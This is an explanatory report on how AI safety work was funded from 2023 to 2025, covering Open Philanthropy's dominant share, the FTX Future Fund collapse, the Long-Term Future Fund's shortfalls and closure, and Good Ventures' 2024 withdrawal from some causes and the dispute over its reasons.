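# AI safety's dependence on Open Philanthropy: the funding debates of 2023 to 2025

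## Who paid for AI safety work, and how large Open Philanthropy's share was

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. AI companies pay for some of this work themselves. Nonprofits, university groups and independent researchers do much of the rest, largely with grants. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers, grantmakers and donors argued about how much of the grant money came from one couple, and how dangerous that was. They argued mostly on the website LessWrong and on the forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good.

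The couple are Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune with Facebook and Asana, and Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no full-time staff. It relies for nearly all its giving on Open Philanthropy, which chooses causes, investigates possible grants and recommends the ones it thinks best. Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre on philanthropy, that the couple had created Open Philanthropy with the charity evaluator GiveWell instead of hiring their own staff, and had always intended other donors to use its research too.

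Open Philanthropy's staff investigate a project and recommend a sum. Good Ventures then awards the grant, or sometimes a donor-advised fund or a charity affiliated with Open Philanthropy does, and Open Philanthropy's staff arrange the payment. The donors make the final decision, but they also help govern Open Philanthropy. According to its *Governance*, Tuna chairs both of its governing boards, Moskovitz sits on both, and the couple cover its running costs. In 2023 Good Ventures gave $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, for causes from global health to AI, and only about $4 million without it.

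Donors other than Good Ventures have since given more. Open Philanthropy said they provided about 15% of the funds it raised or directed in 2024, and Alexander Berger, its chief executive, reported that they provided over $200 million in 2025, out of a total of more than $1 billion. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving that year and attributed the change to its growing work for these donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

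Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023, updated in January 2025) ranks the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) as the second-largest funder of AI safety, after Open Philanthropy. Most of SFF's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of a group of funds called EA Funds, was much smaller and made small grants, many to individuals. It raised part of its money from the other two funders. The median AI safety grant was about $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, $100,000 at SFF and $25,000 at the LTFF, so the three were not really substitutes for one another. A person who needed six months' salary to try out a research idea went to the LTFF.

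### What the FTX collapse took away

The FTX Future Fund was another large funder for most of 2022. It launched that February with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which 76, worth about $20 million, were for AI. McAleese puts the fund's AI safety grants up to August at about $32 million.

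The field lost grantmakers as well as money when the Future Fund collapsed. The fund had given more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to grant at their discretion, a method called regranting. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants, and the fund's staff usually approved their choices within 72 hours. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, but those who had still well outnumbered Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety staff. In September 2023, one person there worked mainly on technical AI safety grants.

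FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team resigned the same day and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour its commitments. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI 2023), summarising a Reuters report, described university researchers who never got the money they had been promised and others who were trying to repay grants before a court could order them to.

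FTX's grantees might have to repay their grants because US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate recover some of the payments the company made before it failed. Recovery is easiest for payments from the last 90 days, which here meant after about 11 August 2022. The estate can go back two years if it can show that the company was moving assets out of its creditors' reach. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that then housed 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and other EA projects, paid back $26,786,503, which was everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to its announcement *EV updates*. The Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, said in a statement preserved by Longterm Wiki that its $1.25 million grant belonged morally, if perhaps not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it intended to return the money. In *FTX, Golden Geese,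 and the Widow's Mite*, an individual recipient describes waiting for the estate to ask for a regrant back, even though it fell outside the 90 days.

Some organisations had to find money for work they had already done, just as the only new funder that might have rivalled Open Philanthropy disappeared.

### Three meanings of dependence

The claim that AI safety depended on Open Philanthropy could mean several things, each of which needs its own evidence.

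People who described AI safety as dependent on Open Philanthropy could mean its *field share*, the fraction of all AI safety money that came from it. They could also mean its *budget share* at a particular organisation, the fraction of that organisation's income that came from it, or its *deciding power*, the extent to which its refusal to fund a project determined whether the project could happen.

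A funder that provides a modest share of the field's money can still supply nearly all of one institute's budget. Even a large share of the field's money gives a funder little power over which projects get funded if other funders readily support what it turns down. It has a great deal of power if they wait to see what it does first.

### Counting the money

The shares of AI safety funding below are calculated from McAleese's figures. He went through the public grant databases of the main funds, picked out grants aimed at the risks of advanced AI (excluding work on fairness, privacy or jobs) and added them up by year. For 2023 he counted about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from SFF and $4.3 million from the LTFF. He later compiled a longer list for 2024.

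| What the total includes | Total | Open Philanthropy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three funds, 2023 | $80.3M | $46M | 57% |
| Three funds, 2023, with Open Philanthropy's money inside the LTFF traced back to it | $80.3M | $48M | 60% |
| Three funds and company safety teams, 2023 | $112.3M | $46M | 41% |
| McAleese's full list, 2024 | $111.2M | $63.6M | 57% |
| Full list for 2024, without government and company programmes | $88.3M | $63.6M | 72% |

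The 60% comes from undoing a correction for double counting. If Open Philanthropy gives the LTFF a dollar and the LTFF gives it to a researcher, both databases list it, and a simple sum would count it twice. McAleese therefore subtracts Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF from Open Philanthropy's total. This makes the overall total right but credits the LTFF with money that came from Open Philanthropy. In 2023 the LTFF received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy and granted $6.67 million in all. A little under half of the LTFF's AI safety grants, or about $2 million, therefore came from Open Philanthropy.

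Company spending affects Open Philanthropy's share more, but the estimate is much rougher. McAleese estimated the size of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, multiplied by a typical salary, and then doubled the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. (At two nonprofits whose tax returns he checked, total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times wages.) This gave $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Across that range, Open Philanthropy's share falls from 46% to 34%. It is not obvious that company spending should be included. It pays for safety research, so it belongs in a measure of the field's total effort, but a nonprofit that loses a grant cannot apply for that money.

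A second problem with the databases is timing. Open Philanthropy often commits several years of money at once, and McAleese's chart shows the whole sum in the year of the award. In 2021 it gave $11 million over five years to CHAI, an AI safety centre at Berkeley. Spread evenly, that is $2.2 million a year, so the chart overstates what CHAI had to spend in 2021 by $8.8 million and understates it by $2.2 million in each of the next four years. A smaller grant, *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support (2023)*, gave the nonprofit that runs LessWrong $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work that Open Philanthropy would no longer support. A few grants like these can move a year's share by several percentage points even if nobody's spending changes.

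Even so, the change from 2023 to 2024 looks too big to be explained by timing alone. Counting only the same three funds in both years, Open Philanthropy's share rose from 57% to 79%, partly because SFF's AI safety grants fell from about $30 million to $13.2 million. The increase is harder to see in the full 2024 list, which also includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation, $9.9 million from an OpenAI grant programme and $3 million from a fund set up by an association of AI companies.

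### "Over half" and "80%"

A grant recommender in SFF's 2024 round wrote afterwards that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. McAleese's figures support this. Open Philanthropy's share was 57% or 60% in 2023, based on his three funds, and 72% in 2024, based on his list without the government and company programmes. His 2023 total leaves out small donors, but adding a few million dollars for them would still leave Open Philanthropy above half. These figures are for Open Philanthropy rather than Good Ventures, but the difference is small because Open Philanthropy generally kept other donors' grants out of its public database, so the grants counted there are very nearly all Good Ventures' money.

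The same recommender wrote that organisations eligible for Good Ventures money often got 80% of their funding from it. McAleese's figures cannot test this, because they record what funders gave and not each recipient's total income, but they do show that it is arithmetically plausible. If Good Ventures supplies 60% of the field's money, and organisations that get nothing from it spend a quarter of the total, then its average share among the rest is 80%. The quarter is an assumption, though, and individual organisations' shares could differ widely from the average. At the LTFF, for which a breakdown exists, Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the money in 2022 and direct donations about half. The LTFF may not be typical, because it also raised money from the public, which most research nonprofits do much less. The 80% is best taken as an informed person's impression. Checking it would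 require the accounts of a few dozen organisations.

### What the technical grants went to

Open Philanthropy's choice of grants is a better guide to its deciding power than either percentage. A LessWrong post of October 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, examined those choices. Its author downloaded the grants that Open Philanthropy listed under risks from advanced AI, excluded the policy grants and sorted the rest by research area, mostly from their titles. The total for 2024 so far was $28 million, and 68% of it went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. Excluding these, technical grants fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and were projected to fall to $10.8 million in 2024, 83% below the 2022 figure. The author worried that the field would learn in detail how dangerous systems emerge and do nothing to stop anyone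 building them.

An Open Philanthropy grantmaker answered that two months of the year remained and that some approved grants were not yet on the website. The grantmaker also disputed the worry itself, arguing that test results can persuade people to put safeguards in place. The grantmaker was right about the numbers. Open Philanthropy later said that its technical grants for 2024 totaled roughly $50 million, and that roughly $25 million had gone to benchmarks for AI agents. If both figures cover the same set of grants, about $25 million was left for everything else, and the fall since 2022 was still large, but nearer 60% than 83%.

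The post's figure for 2023 is also hard to reconcile with McAleese's. If $43.4 million went to technical work other than evaluations, and $46 million went to AI safety altogether, then policy and evaluations got only $2.6 million, which is hard to believe of a funder with a separate AI governance team. The post and McAleese probably sorted or dated some grants differently. McAleese's figure may be too low, since other observers counted about $36 million in public grants by July 2023, which implied about $60 million for the year. At $60 million, Open Philanthropy's share of the three funds would be 64%.

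Most of the evaluation money in 2024 came from a single call for proposals, so one team's choice of topic shaped most of what the field's main funder spent on technical research that year. The funder's delays also affected the field. Peter Favaloro, who took over Open Philanthropy's technical grants in late 2024, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held the grants back too much and that the organisation had struggled to hire more. In its review of the year, Open Philanthropy called its rate of technical spending "too slow" and partly attributed it to disappointment with what its earlier technical grants had achieved.

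Favaloro, however, reported that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. If so, more staff would not have released as much money as the critics supposed. But Open Philanthropy itself judged which projects were excellent, and those that fell short had few other sizable funders to apply to.

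## The funding gap for small projects and the Long-Term Future Fund

For years, grantmakers had told John Wentworth, an independent researcher living on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), that they had more money than good projects. In July 2023 he wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that this had reversed "within the past month or two", at least for alignment, the research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Wentworth was not a grantmaker and said he was mostly passing on word of mouth. He had heard that the LTFF could no longer afford every grant it wanted to make, and that Lightspeed Grants, a new funding round, had far more promising applicants than it could fund.

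Two months later Ajeya Cotra, who handled technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, described nearly the opposite problem. Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety but lacked the staff. All three of its teams that dealt with AI were understaffed, and Cotra was the only person on hers. She had begun making grants in November 2022 and spent the first few months assessing applicants who had lost FTX money, most of them academics. Since then, renewals and referrals had taken up much of her time, and she had put off an open call for proposals because she could not have kept up with the replies.

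Both accounts can be true, because a grant needs both money and someone to assess it. Open Philanthropy had the money, but people at the LTFF had already read the applications. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, an overview from October 2023, concluded that the field could use more money even though Open Philanthropy was "primarily grantmaker-constrained", meaning that staff time limited its grants more than money did.

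The two funders also saw mostly different applicants. The LTFF's managers took public questions in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, by Linch, calebp and colleagues. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF and also worked at Open Philanthropy, estimated there that only about 10% of the LTFF's better applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, added that Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to assessing good applications that the LTFF could not afford. Bergal warned readers not to conclude from a lack of Open Philanthropy funding that a project was poor.

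Small projects do badly whether a funder is short of staff or short of money. One reply to Wentworth compared the two funders' AI safety grants for 2022. Open Philanthropy had made 53 grants, averaging about $1.3 million, and the LTFF had made 135, averaging $38,000. If a small grant takes roughly as much work to assess as a large one, as the commenter supposed, a funder short of staff can distribute more money by making a few large grants to organisations it already knows. A funder short of money turns down its most doubtful applicants, who are often people without a track record. Cotra wrote that Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to retrain, partly because grants to start organisations had often led to complications and senior staff had not had time to work out a policy on them.

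### What counts as a gap

A funding gap is the money a funder lacks for work above its funding bar, the lowest expected value at which it will make a grant. A long queue of applicants does not prove that a gap exists. Lightspeed had $5 million for about 600 applicants, who asked for roughly $150 million in total. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* pointed out that nobody outside Lightspeed knew how many of the unfunded applications were above the bar. A reader of Wentworth's post built a rough model in which the high-quality requests totaled only $2 million to $3 million, less than Lightspeed had to give. The model's range ran from $25,000 to $25 million, so it is weak evidence.

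The LTFF had better evidence, because its managers had scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average score passed a threshold. For Zhang and Parikh's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and calculated the cost of funding all those above each threshold. (Linchuan Zhang is the fund manager who posts as Linch.) Funding everything above 2.5, the threshold from November 2022 to July 2023, would cost about $5 million over six months, and using the older threshold of 2.0 would cost $7.5 million. By August the fund had raised its threshold to 2.9.

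Zhang and Parikh also created examples of typical grants at each funding level by combining details from real applications. With $1 million, the fund could give someone with a doctorate in machine learning $120,000 to spend a year on a new way of interpreting AI models. With $5 million, it could also give a recent master's graduate $75,000 to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher. With a further $2.5 million, it could pay a communications firm $58,000 to coach people at organisations working on the long-term future. A donor could reasonably want to fund the first two grants but have doubts about the third.

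The LTFF's funding gap was much smaller at a threshold of 2.9 than at the one it had used until July. Its managers did not all want the whole gap filled. Oliver Habryka thought the next $1.3 million would go to some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker, but he was unsure about the value of anything beyond about $2 million.

During the shortage, the fund put roughly the bottom 40% of its above-bar grants on hold, according to the discussion under *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023). At least one applicant had not heard about the hold, and another had emailed twice in four months without getting an answer.

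### Separating from Open Philanthropy

The LTFF was asking for money while loosening its ties to its largest donor, Open Philanthropy, which had been giving it fixed grants and paying all of EA Funds' operating costs, about $700,000 a year. Bergal worked for both Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, as did Max Daniel, who chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), a sister fund that pays for projects to build the EA movement. Claire Zabel, who supervised them both at Open Philanthropy, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised Parikh.

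*EA Funds organisational update* (2023) announced in August that EA Funds and Open Philanthropy would separate further. Parikh hoped that this would make small projects less reliant on one funder and people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. It would also let EA Funds support work Open Philanthropy thought less promising, and lower the risk that either organisation's actions would damage the other. Both chairs would step down, and Parikh would report to a different board member. Instead of fixed grants, Open Philanthropy would give each fund $2 for every $1 the public donated over the next six months, up to $3.5 million per fund.

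The separation was incomplete because the new rule applied only to chairs, so other fund managers could still work at both places. It also meant the funds lost experienced people at a bad time. Habryka estimated that the LTFF had about 1.5 full-time-equivalent staff in total, handling about 250 grants a year, and Parikh expected the chairs to be hard to replace.

The August announcement included an appeal for donations. The LTFF wanted to grant $1 million a month and expected $120,000 a month from donors. Matching would add two dollars for each dollar donated, bringing the total to $360,000 and leaving the fund $640,000 short. The announcement said that another $213,000 a month from donors would close the gap.

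That sum did not account for Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million cap on matching funds. The extra donations came to $1.27 million over six months, on top of the $720,000 already expected. Matching the full $1.99 million at two to one would have taken $3.98 million, which was $480,000 over the cap. Linch (2023) corrected the figures in a second appeal on 29 August, which also added $200,000 for the LTFF's share of running costs.

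| LTFF, six months | First appeal | Second appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Money wanted | $6M | $6.2M |
| Donations expected | $720,000 | $700,000 |
| Expected total after matching | $2.16M | $2.1M |
| Shortfall | $3.84M | $4.1M |
| Extra donations needed | $1.27M | $2M |

In the second version, Open Philanthropy would match the first $1.05 million of the extra donations. That would use up the cap, and donors would have to supply the last $950,000 on their own. The correction raised the amount requested from donors by more than half, although the fund's needs had hardly changed.

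### Whether matching reduced dependence

Matching increased the LTFF's dependence on Open Philanthropy, measured by budget share. Open Philanthropy's share was about 40% in 2022, or 45% according to EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023). Under matching, it would provide two thirds of any fully matched sum. If the LTFF had reached its $6.2 million target, with the last donations unmatched, Open Philanthropy's share would still have been 56%.

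Linch explained that under the old arrangement, an extra dollar from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less and spend it elsewhere. Under the match, Open Philanthropy would provide the matching money only if outside donors gave. Zabel wrote that the aim was to amplify the judgement of people outside Open Philanthropy, and that people should not necessarily read the match as a strong endorsement of the funds.

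This is a fair reply about decision-making power, but Open Philanthropy still set the matching rate, the cap and the end date. It also required the funds to keep operating much as before. It would not match donors who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year combined, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel's reason was that matching such donors could make the funds more dependent on existing large donors. The exclusion also meant that the donors most able to replace Open Philanthropy got no extra encouragement to do so.

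Zabel said that Open Philanthropy would otherwise probably have spent the matching money on other grants in the same broad area, so the match did not necessarily bring new money into the field either. A donor who thought those grants as good as the LTFF's would gain nothing from the match, while one who thought them worthless would triple the value of a donation. Zhang and Parikh allowed for this range when advising donors whether to give to the LTFF or elsewhere.

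The results partly support the reply. By 13 September the LTFF had raised $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching. That was enough for $550,000 a month, still $450,000 below target. Linch described both funds as "no longer very funding constrained" for the period, though still able to use more. By 21 December donors had filled the LTFF's match, but the EAIF, on identical terms, had drawn only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million. Open Philanthropy had supplied 84% of the EAIF's money in 2022, so the EAIF needed other donors more than the LTFF did, but it failed to attract enough of them.

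### From shortage to closure

The match was filled, but the LTFF still did not reach $1 million a month. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the fund paid out $5.36 million in the eleven months from May 2023, or about $490,000 a month. It accepted 19% of applications, down from 30% in the year to March 2023.

The LTFF was slow to make decisions throughout this period. Bergal wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that the fund had not stayed fast or reliable as it grew from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023. Ryan Carey, a forum member, argued in the question session that if the LTFF could not manage the basics, people who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should perhaps look elsewhere. Parikh answered that the other funders were not clearly faster, and Habryka blamed a roughly fivefold rise in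 applications. The lack of money added to the delays, because managers held on to good applications in case more donations arrived and spent time fundraising instead of replying to applicants.

In December 2024 the LTFF again asked for support, this time arguing that nobody else did all of its work. It said that most large funders would not make grants below a few hundred thousand dollars, that others took applications only at certain times, and that many avoided anything controversial. The LTFF funded researchers outside the AI companies, people changing careers and odd projects that other funders would not support. It said it needed well over $1 million a year to do this properly, since $1 million paid for only about ten people. It acknowledged that training programmes had begun to take over some of the career work, but doubted that anyone would soon replace the rest.

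In 2025 the LTFF made 20 grants, worth $1.2 million, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey by the small-grants platform Manifund. The bulletin puts the fund's earlier giving at $5 million to $6 million a year, which fits 2023 but is too low for 2022, when the fund's managers counted about $10 million. EA Funds adds some grants to its public database late, so the 2025 figure may still rise, but the drop would probably remain large.

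EA Funds closed the LTFF in August 2026. The fund still had about $3.7 million, three times its recorded grants for all of 2025, so a lack of money does not explain the closure well. The reasons given in Parikh's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) are mostly about people. The managers had other work they thought more valuable, and several would continue making grants part-time elsewhere. Parikh also described friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that by then ran EA Funds. Grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics took a lot of time and exposed the charity to legal risk, and Parikh had gradually limited what he would consider.

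Lack of money limited the LTFF most in 2023, when it was holding back grants it had already judged good enough. By 2025 its managers' limited time and its host's caution probably mattered more, though Parikh did not say how many grants either had prevented. Parikh noted that other funders had started making many small grants, which may have reduced the need for the LTFF. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, runs the largest such programme by number of grants in Manifund's survey, and had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026. It paid out almost all of that money in 2026, too late to explain the LTFF's decline in 2025. Coefficient Giving, the new name for Open Philanthropy, is one of BlueDot's backers and gave it $25.6 million over three years.

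The LTFF set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects within its remit, and about $0.9 million to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. This is less than the LTFF had wanted to spend each month in 2023. Lundin's *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) says the new fund will take open applications and typically make grants below $150,000. Lowe Lundin runs it full-time, which should help with the delays. It remains inside the Centre for Effective Altruism, which is trying to make awkward kinds of grant easier to process. By 1 November, EA Funds' database listed no grants from the new fund, but it also listed no third-quarter grants from the other funds. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) says that the organisation, which advises donors, will not apply its assessment of the LTFF to the new fund, which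 has a different team, and plans to evaluate the new fund in early 2027.

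## What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024, and the dispute over why

The LTFF had run short of money and of people to assess applications. In June 2024 some grantees faced a different problem when Good Ventures decided to stop funding some kinds of work, no matter how highly Open Philanthropy's staff rated them.

Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", lines of work within its larger focus areas. These made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole programme and generally expected to give more in its existing areas, but by default it would not take on new causes in the near term. Good Ventures said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

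Good Ventures gave about $579 million in 2023, so by that year's figures the exits came to less than $29 million a year. For AI safety, the upper limit was $4.6 million to $6.4 million, a tenth of McAleese's totals for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2023 and 2024. This limit is rough, because Good Ventures may have defined its focus areas differently.

Both percentages also leave out work that Good Ventures declined to start. *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024), posted to the EA Forum on 14 June, gives an example. Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could matter morally for their own sake, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. Such a refusal barely affects the 5% figure, however much it matters to a young field.

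### Which areas lost money

Neither organisation published a list of the sub-causes, so grantees and commenters pieced one together. A few months later a forum member asked grantees, in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* In late 2024 Benjamin Todd, the SFF grant recommender who had estimated Good Ventures' share of the field, added his own categories in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*.

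| Area | Who reported the exit or refusal | Replacement money by late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger, Todd | Some, with no long-term commitments |
| Wild animal welfare | Rethink Priorities, Wild Animal Initiative | The Navigation Fund covered Wild Animal Initiative's gap |
| Farmed shrimp and insects | Rethink Priorities, Shrimp Welfare Project, Arthropoda Foundation | The Navigation Fund covered part |
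| Rationalist groups, including LessWrong | Habryka, Todd | LessWrong's parent organisation had a large shortfall |
| Some right-of-centre US policy work on AI | Habryka, Todd | Some, from other donors |
| Outreach to high-school students | Leaf, Todd | Leaf knew of none |

The evidence is strongest for digital minds and the animal work, since Berger himself named digital minds and several organisations described losing their animal welfare grants. The reports about rationalists, the community that grew up around LessWrong, came partly from a critic who had lost funding, but Moskovitz's comments support them. Leaf, which runs programmes for teenagers, attributed its loss of funding to an Open Philanthropy policy on minors, which may have been a separate decision. One commenter listed gene editing without giving a source.

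Little of this was core AI safety research. The clearest exception was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, which Todd placed among the rationalist groups. Todd wrote that Good Ventures still funded technical nonprofits such as FAR AI, though probably too little. Moskovitz said he made the cuts partly to make room for AI safety, which deserved more of his attention at the time.

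For groups that did lose money, the effect could be large. The Shrimp Welfare Project had received 80% to 90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the crypto entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, agreed to cover the gap through 2026. This brought another donor into the field, but the project could easily become as dependent on the Navigation Fund as it had been on Good Ventures. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, got a similar commitment for its insect work but not for its other invertebrate and wild animal projects.

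Todd guessed that AI safety groups in the excluded categories could reach only about 25% of the available philanthropic money. That fits McAleese's figures for 2024, in which funders other than Open Philanthropy provided 28%. Todd also estimated that these groups had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's latest round, meaning they had to promise that much more good per dollar to win a grant.

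### Time, reputation and responsibility

Good Ventures said it was short of its leaders' time and energy rather than money. It explained that they had to engage with every cause and sub-cause, and that rapid expansion had stretched them too thin. They wanted fewer strategies, in which they felt "more bought in". A commenter under *An update from Good Ventures* asked why digital minds would take up so much more of the leaders' time than technical AI safety, and wrote that if they were simply unconvinced, they should admit it.

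Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He thought Moskovitz and Tuna did not consider the work valuable, and Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. He also suspected that they wanted to avoid anything that would hurt their reputation or was "weird" in ways that might harm them further. Moskovitz replied that he thought all the areas were valuable, at least in expectation. He first agreed about reputation and weirdness, adding that the EA movement was harmed too, but later withdrew his agreement because readers took him to mean only public relations.

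Habryka's larger argument was that Good Ventures had blacklisted certain methods, associations and conclusions, in addition to shortening its list of topics. Open Philanthropy could apparently no longer recommend grants to Lightcone, even though Lightcone worked on AI safety, a cause Good Ventures still supported. Habryka thought that researchers have to be free to follow arguments to unpopular conclusions, and that funders who punish this will drive off capable people. He also expected that a donor who visibly gave in to reputational threats would face more of them.

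Moskovitz conceded much of this. He wrote that he had started with a "scalpel", but could not tell at the time which grants he would later regret, and did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. He had therefore cut broadly where his conviction was low and the potential for pain was high. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, even if funding it did more good than harm in expectation. Habryka took this as confirmation that the policy worked like a blacklist, and said Berger's post should have made that clearer.

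Moskovitz also acknowledged a chilling effect, which he said he had not intended and would try to reduce. He and Habryka disagreed about what drew other donors. Habryka believed that unusual research had attracted McCaleb, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Moskovitz had seen the movement become less appealing to other funders as Good Ventures expanded, and thought the two trends were related. The Navigation Fund's grants for shrimp and insects show that McCaleb's foundation, at least, was willing to pay for unusual causes, but they are not evidence about the donors who stayed away.

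Moskovitz said that funding could harm his reputation, drain his energy, cause him stress and use up his political influence, and that money could not make up for these effects. His national political work made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in it enough to continue. Insect welfare cost little, but after years of thought he was still not convinced that it should take resources from chickens, cows or pigs, and small areas like it kept adding up. He wanted someone who felt strongly about insects to take over.

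Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money made possible. In 2019, Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, then a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed him and Tuna, and a public clarification changed little. He distinguished this kind of trouble from his more personal objection to discovering that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed.

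Nobody in the thread seriously argued that Good Ventures was obliged to fund work its donors did not believe in. One commenter, otherwise disappointed with Open Philanthropy, thought it healthier for projects to find supporters who wholeheartedly wanted them. Good Ventures' motive still mattered to grantees in practice, because knowing it could help them predict what else might lead them to lose funding.

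### How well the explanations fit the cases

The end of funding for digital minds research fits the reputational explanation best. Moskovitz worried that the topic would make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on humanity, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He said he cared about digital minds and hoped another donor would pay for the research, which was still cheap. A commenter under *An update from Good Ventures* argued that if the research embarrassed the whole movement, it would do so whoever funded it, and that a different donor might take less care over its public image. Moskovitz answered that spreading the work across funders would reduce some of the risks some of the time.

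The topic of digital minds also overlapped with AI safety. Another commenter proposed offering AI systems payment to reveal that they were misaligned, which would require some idea of what they wanted. Sceptics replied that an AI would have good reason to suspect a trick, and that most questions about digital minds could wait until more capable AI could help answer them.

Press criticism of EA fits a purely reputational motive less well. One commenter observed that most hostile coverage of EA in the previous year was about AI risk, FTX or billionaire philanthropy, while the abandoned areas had attracted almost none. The possible exception was Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford that an EA charity had bought as a conference venue. A donor who cared only about avoiding bad press would have cut AI safety first. Moskovitz replied that he still expected plenty of bad press, but that doing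 less would bring less of it. He seems to have been willing to accept criticism for the causes he believed in most.

Insect welfare had caused no great scandal, so his lack of conviction and the drain on his attention better explain why Good Ventures stopped funding it. His objection to the rationalists was closer to disapproval. He disliked their habit of "decoupling", which means judging an idea separately from the other views of the person who holds it, because he thought it made room for fringe opinions. He wrote that he could not set the community's norms but could decide whether to "fuel" them. A commenter replied that LessWrong was no edgier than the EA Forum.

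Moskovitz's own formula, low conviction combined with a high potential for pain, fits all these cases. But it is loose enough to fit almost any refusal, so it would have been little use to an organisation trying to work out whether it would lose funding next.

### What Open Philanthropy's staff could still recommend

A reader asked Berger whether Open Philanthropy could still do what it thought most effective. Berger said that staff had always had to put grants through a review, but would now face "somewhat more constraints". Habryka called this a huge change and offered to bet that staff, if surveyed, would say they expected to lose a non-trivial part of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" and said that "huge" was a judgement call.

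Moskovitz thought the question could not be separated from the lack of other donors, because staff could not recommend a grant that Good Ventures had ruled out if they had nobody else to send it to. In his original post, Berger acknowledged that such heavy reliance on one funder was a "structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophes. He argued that more donors would make the field's income more stable and reduce the burden on Good Ventures of being so much larger than the others.

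Commenters disagreed about how hard the staff were looking for these donors. One had heard that staff were told to stop working on certain topics rather than find other money for them. Berger said that Open Philanthropy was open to continuing the work with another funder and had twice invited interested donors to get in touch. The commenter replied that former grantees described something different. Another reader pointed out that Berger had named only digital minds, so a donor who cared about wild animals would not have known from the post that funding for them needed replacing.

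### Notice and candour

Berger apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and for Open Philanthropy's failure to anticipate it. A commenter under *An update from Good Ventures* asked how much time grantees would have, and compared the exits to mass layoffs, for which US law requires notice. When a dominant funder leaves a small field, its grantees all turn to the few remaining donors, just as people laid off together look for the same jobs. The commenter added that the funder's earlier grants had helped create their dependence.

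Grantees seem to have received different amounts of notice. The Shrimp Welfare Project's grant ran until the end of 2025, about eighteen months after the announcement. Habryka said that after six months of delays, while he was still expecting to explain his plans, Open Philanthropy told Lightcone it would fund only LessWrong among its projects. That decision came before the announcement, so it is uncertain how far the two were connected.

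The complaint about candour was that Open Philanthropy's public statements had become too carefully worded. One commenter felt that they were true but looked designed to be defensible, though the commenter exempted Moskovitz's own comments from this criticism. Moskovitz said he would not go into specific decisions because more detail gave people more to attack, and he described the attitude in EA as "give an inch, fight a mile". He clarified that he meant attacks from EAs, not from journalists. He had understandably tired of the argument, but withholding the details made it harder for other donors to take over the abandoned work, as he hoped they would, because they first had to find out what it was.

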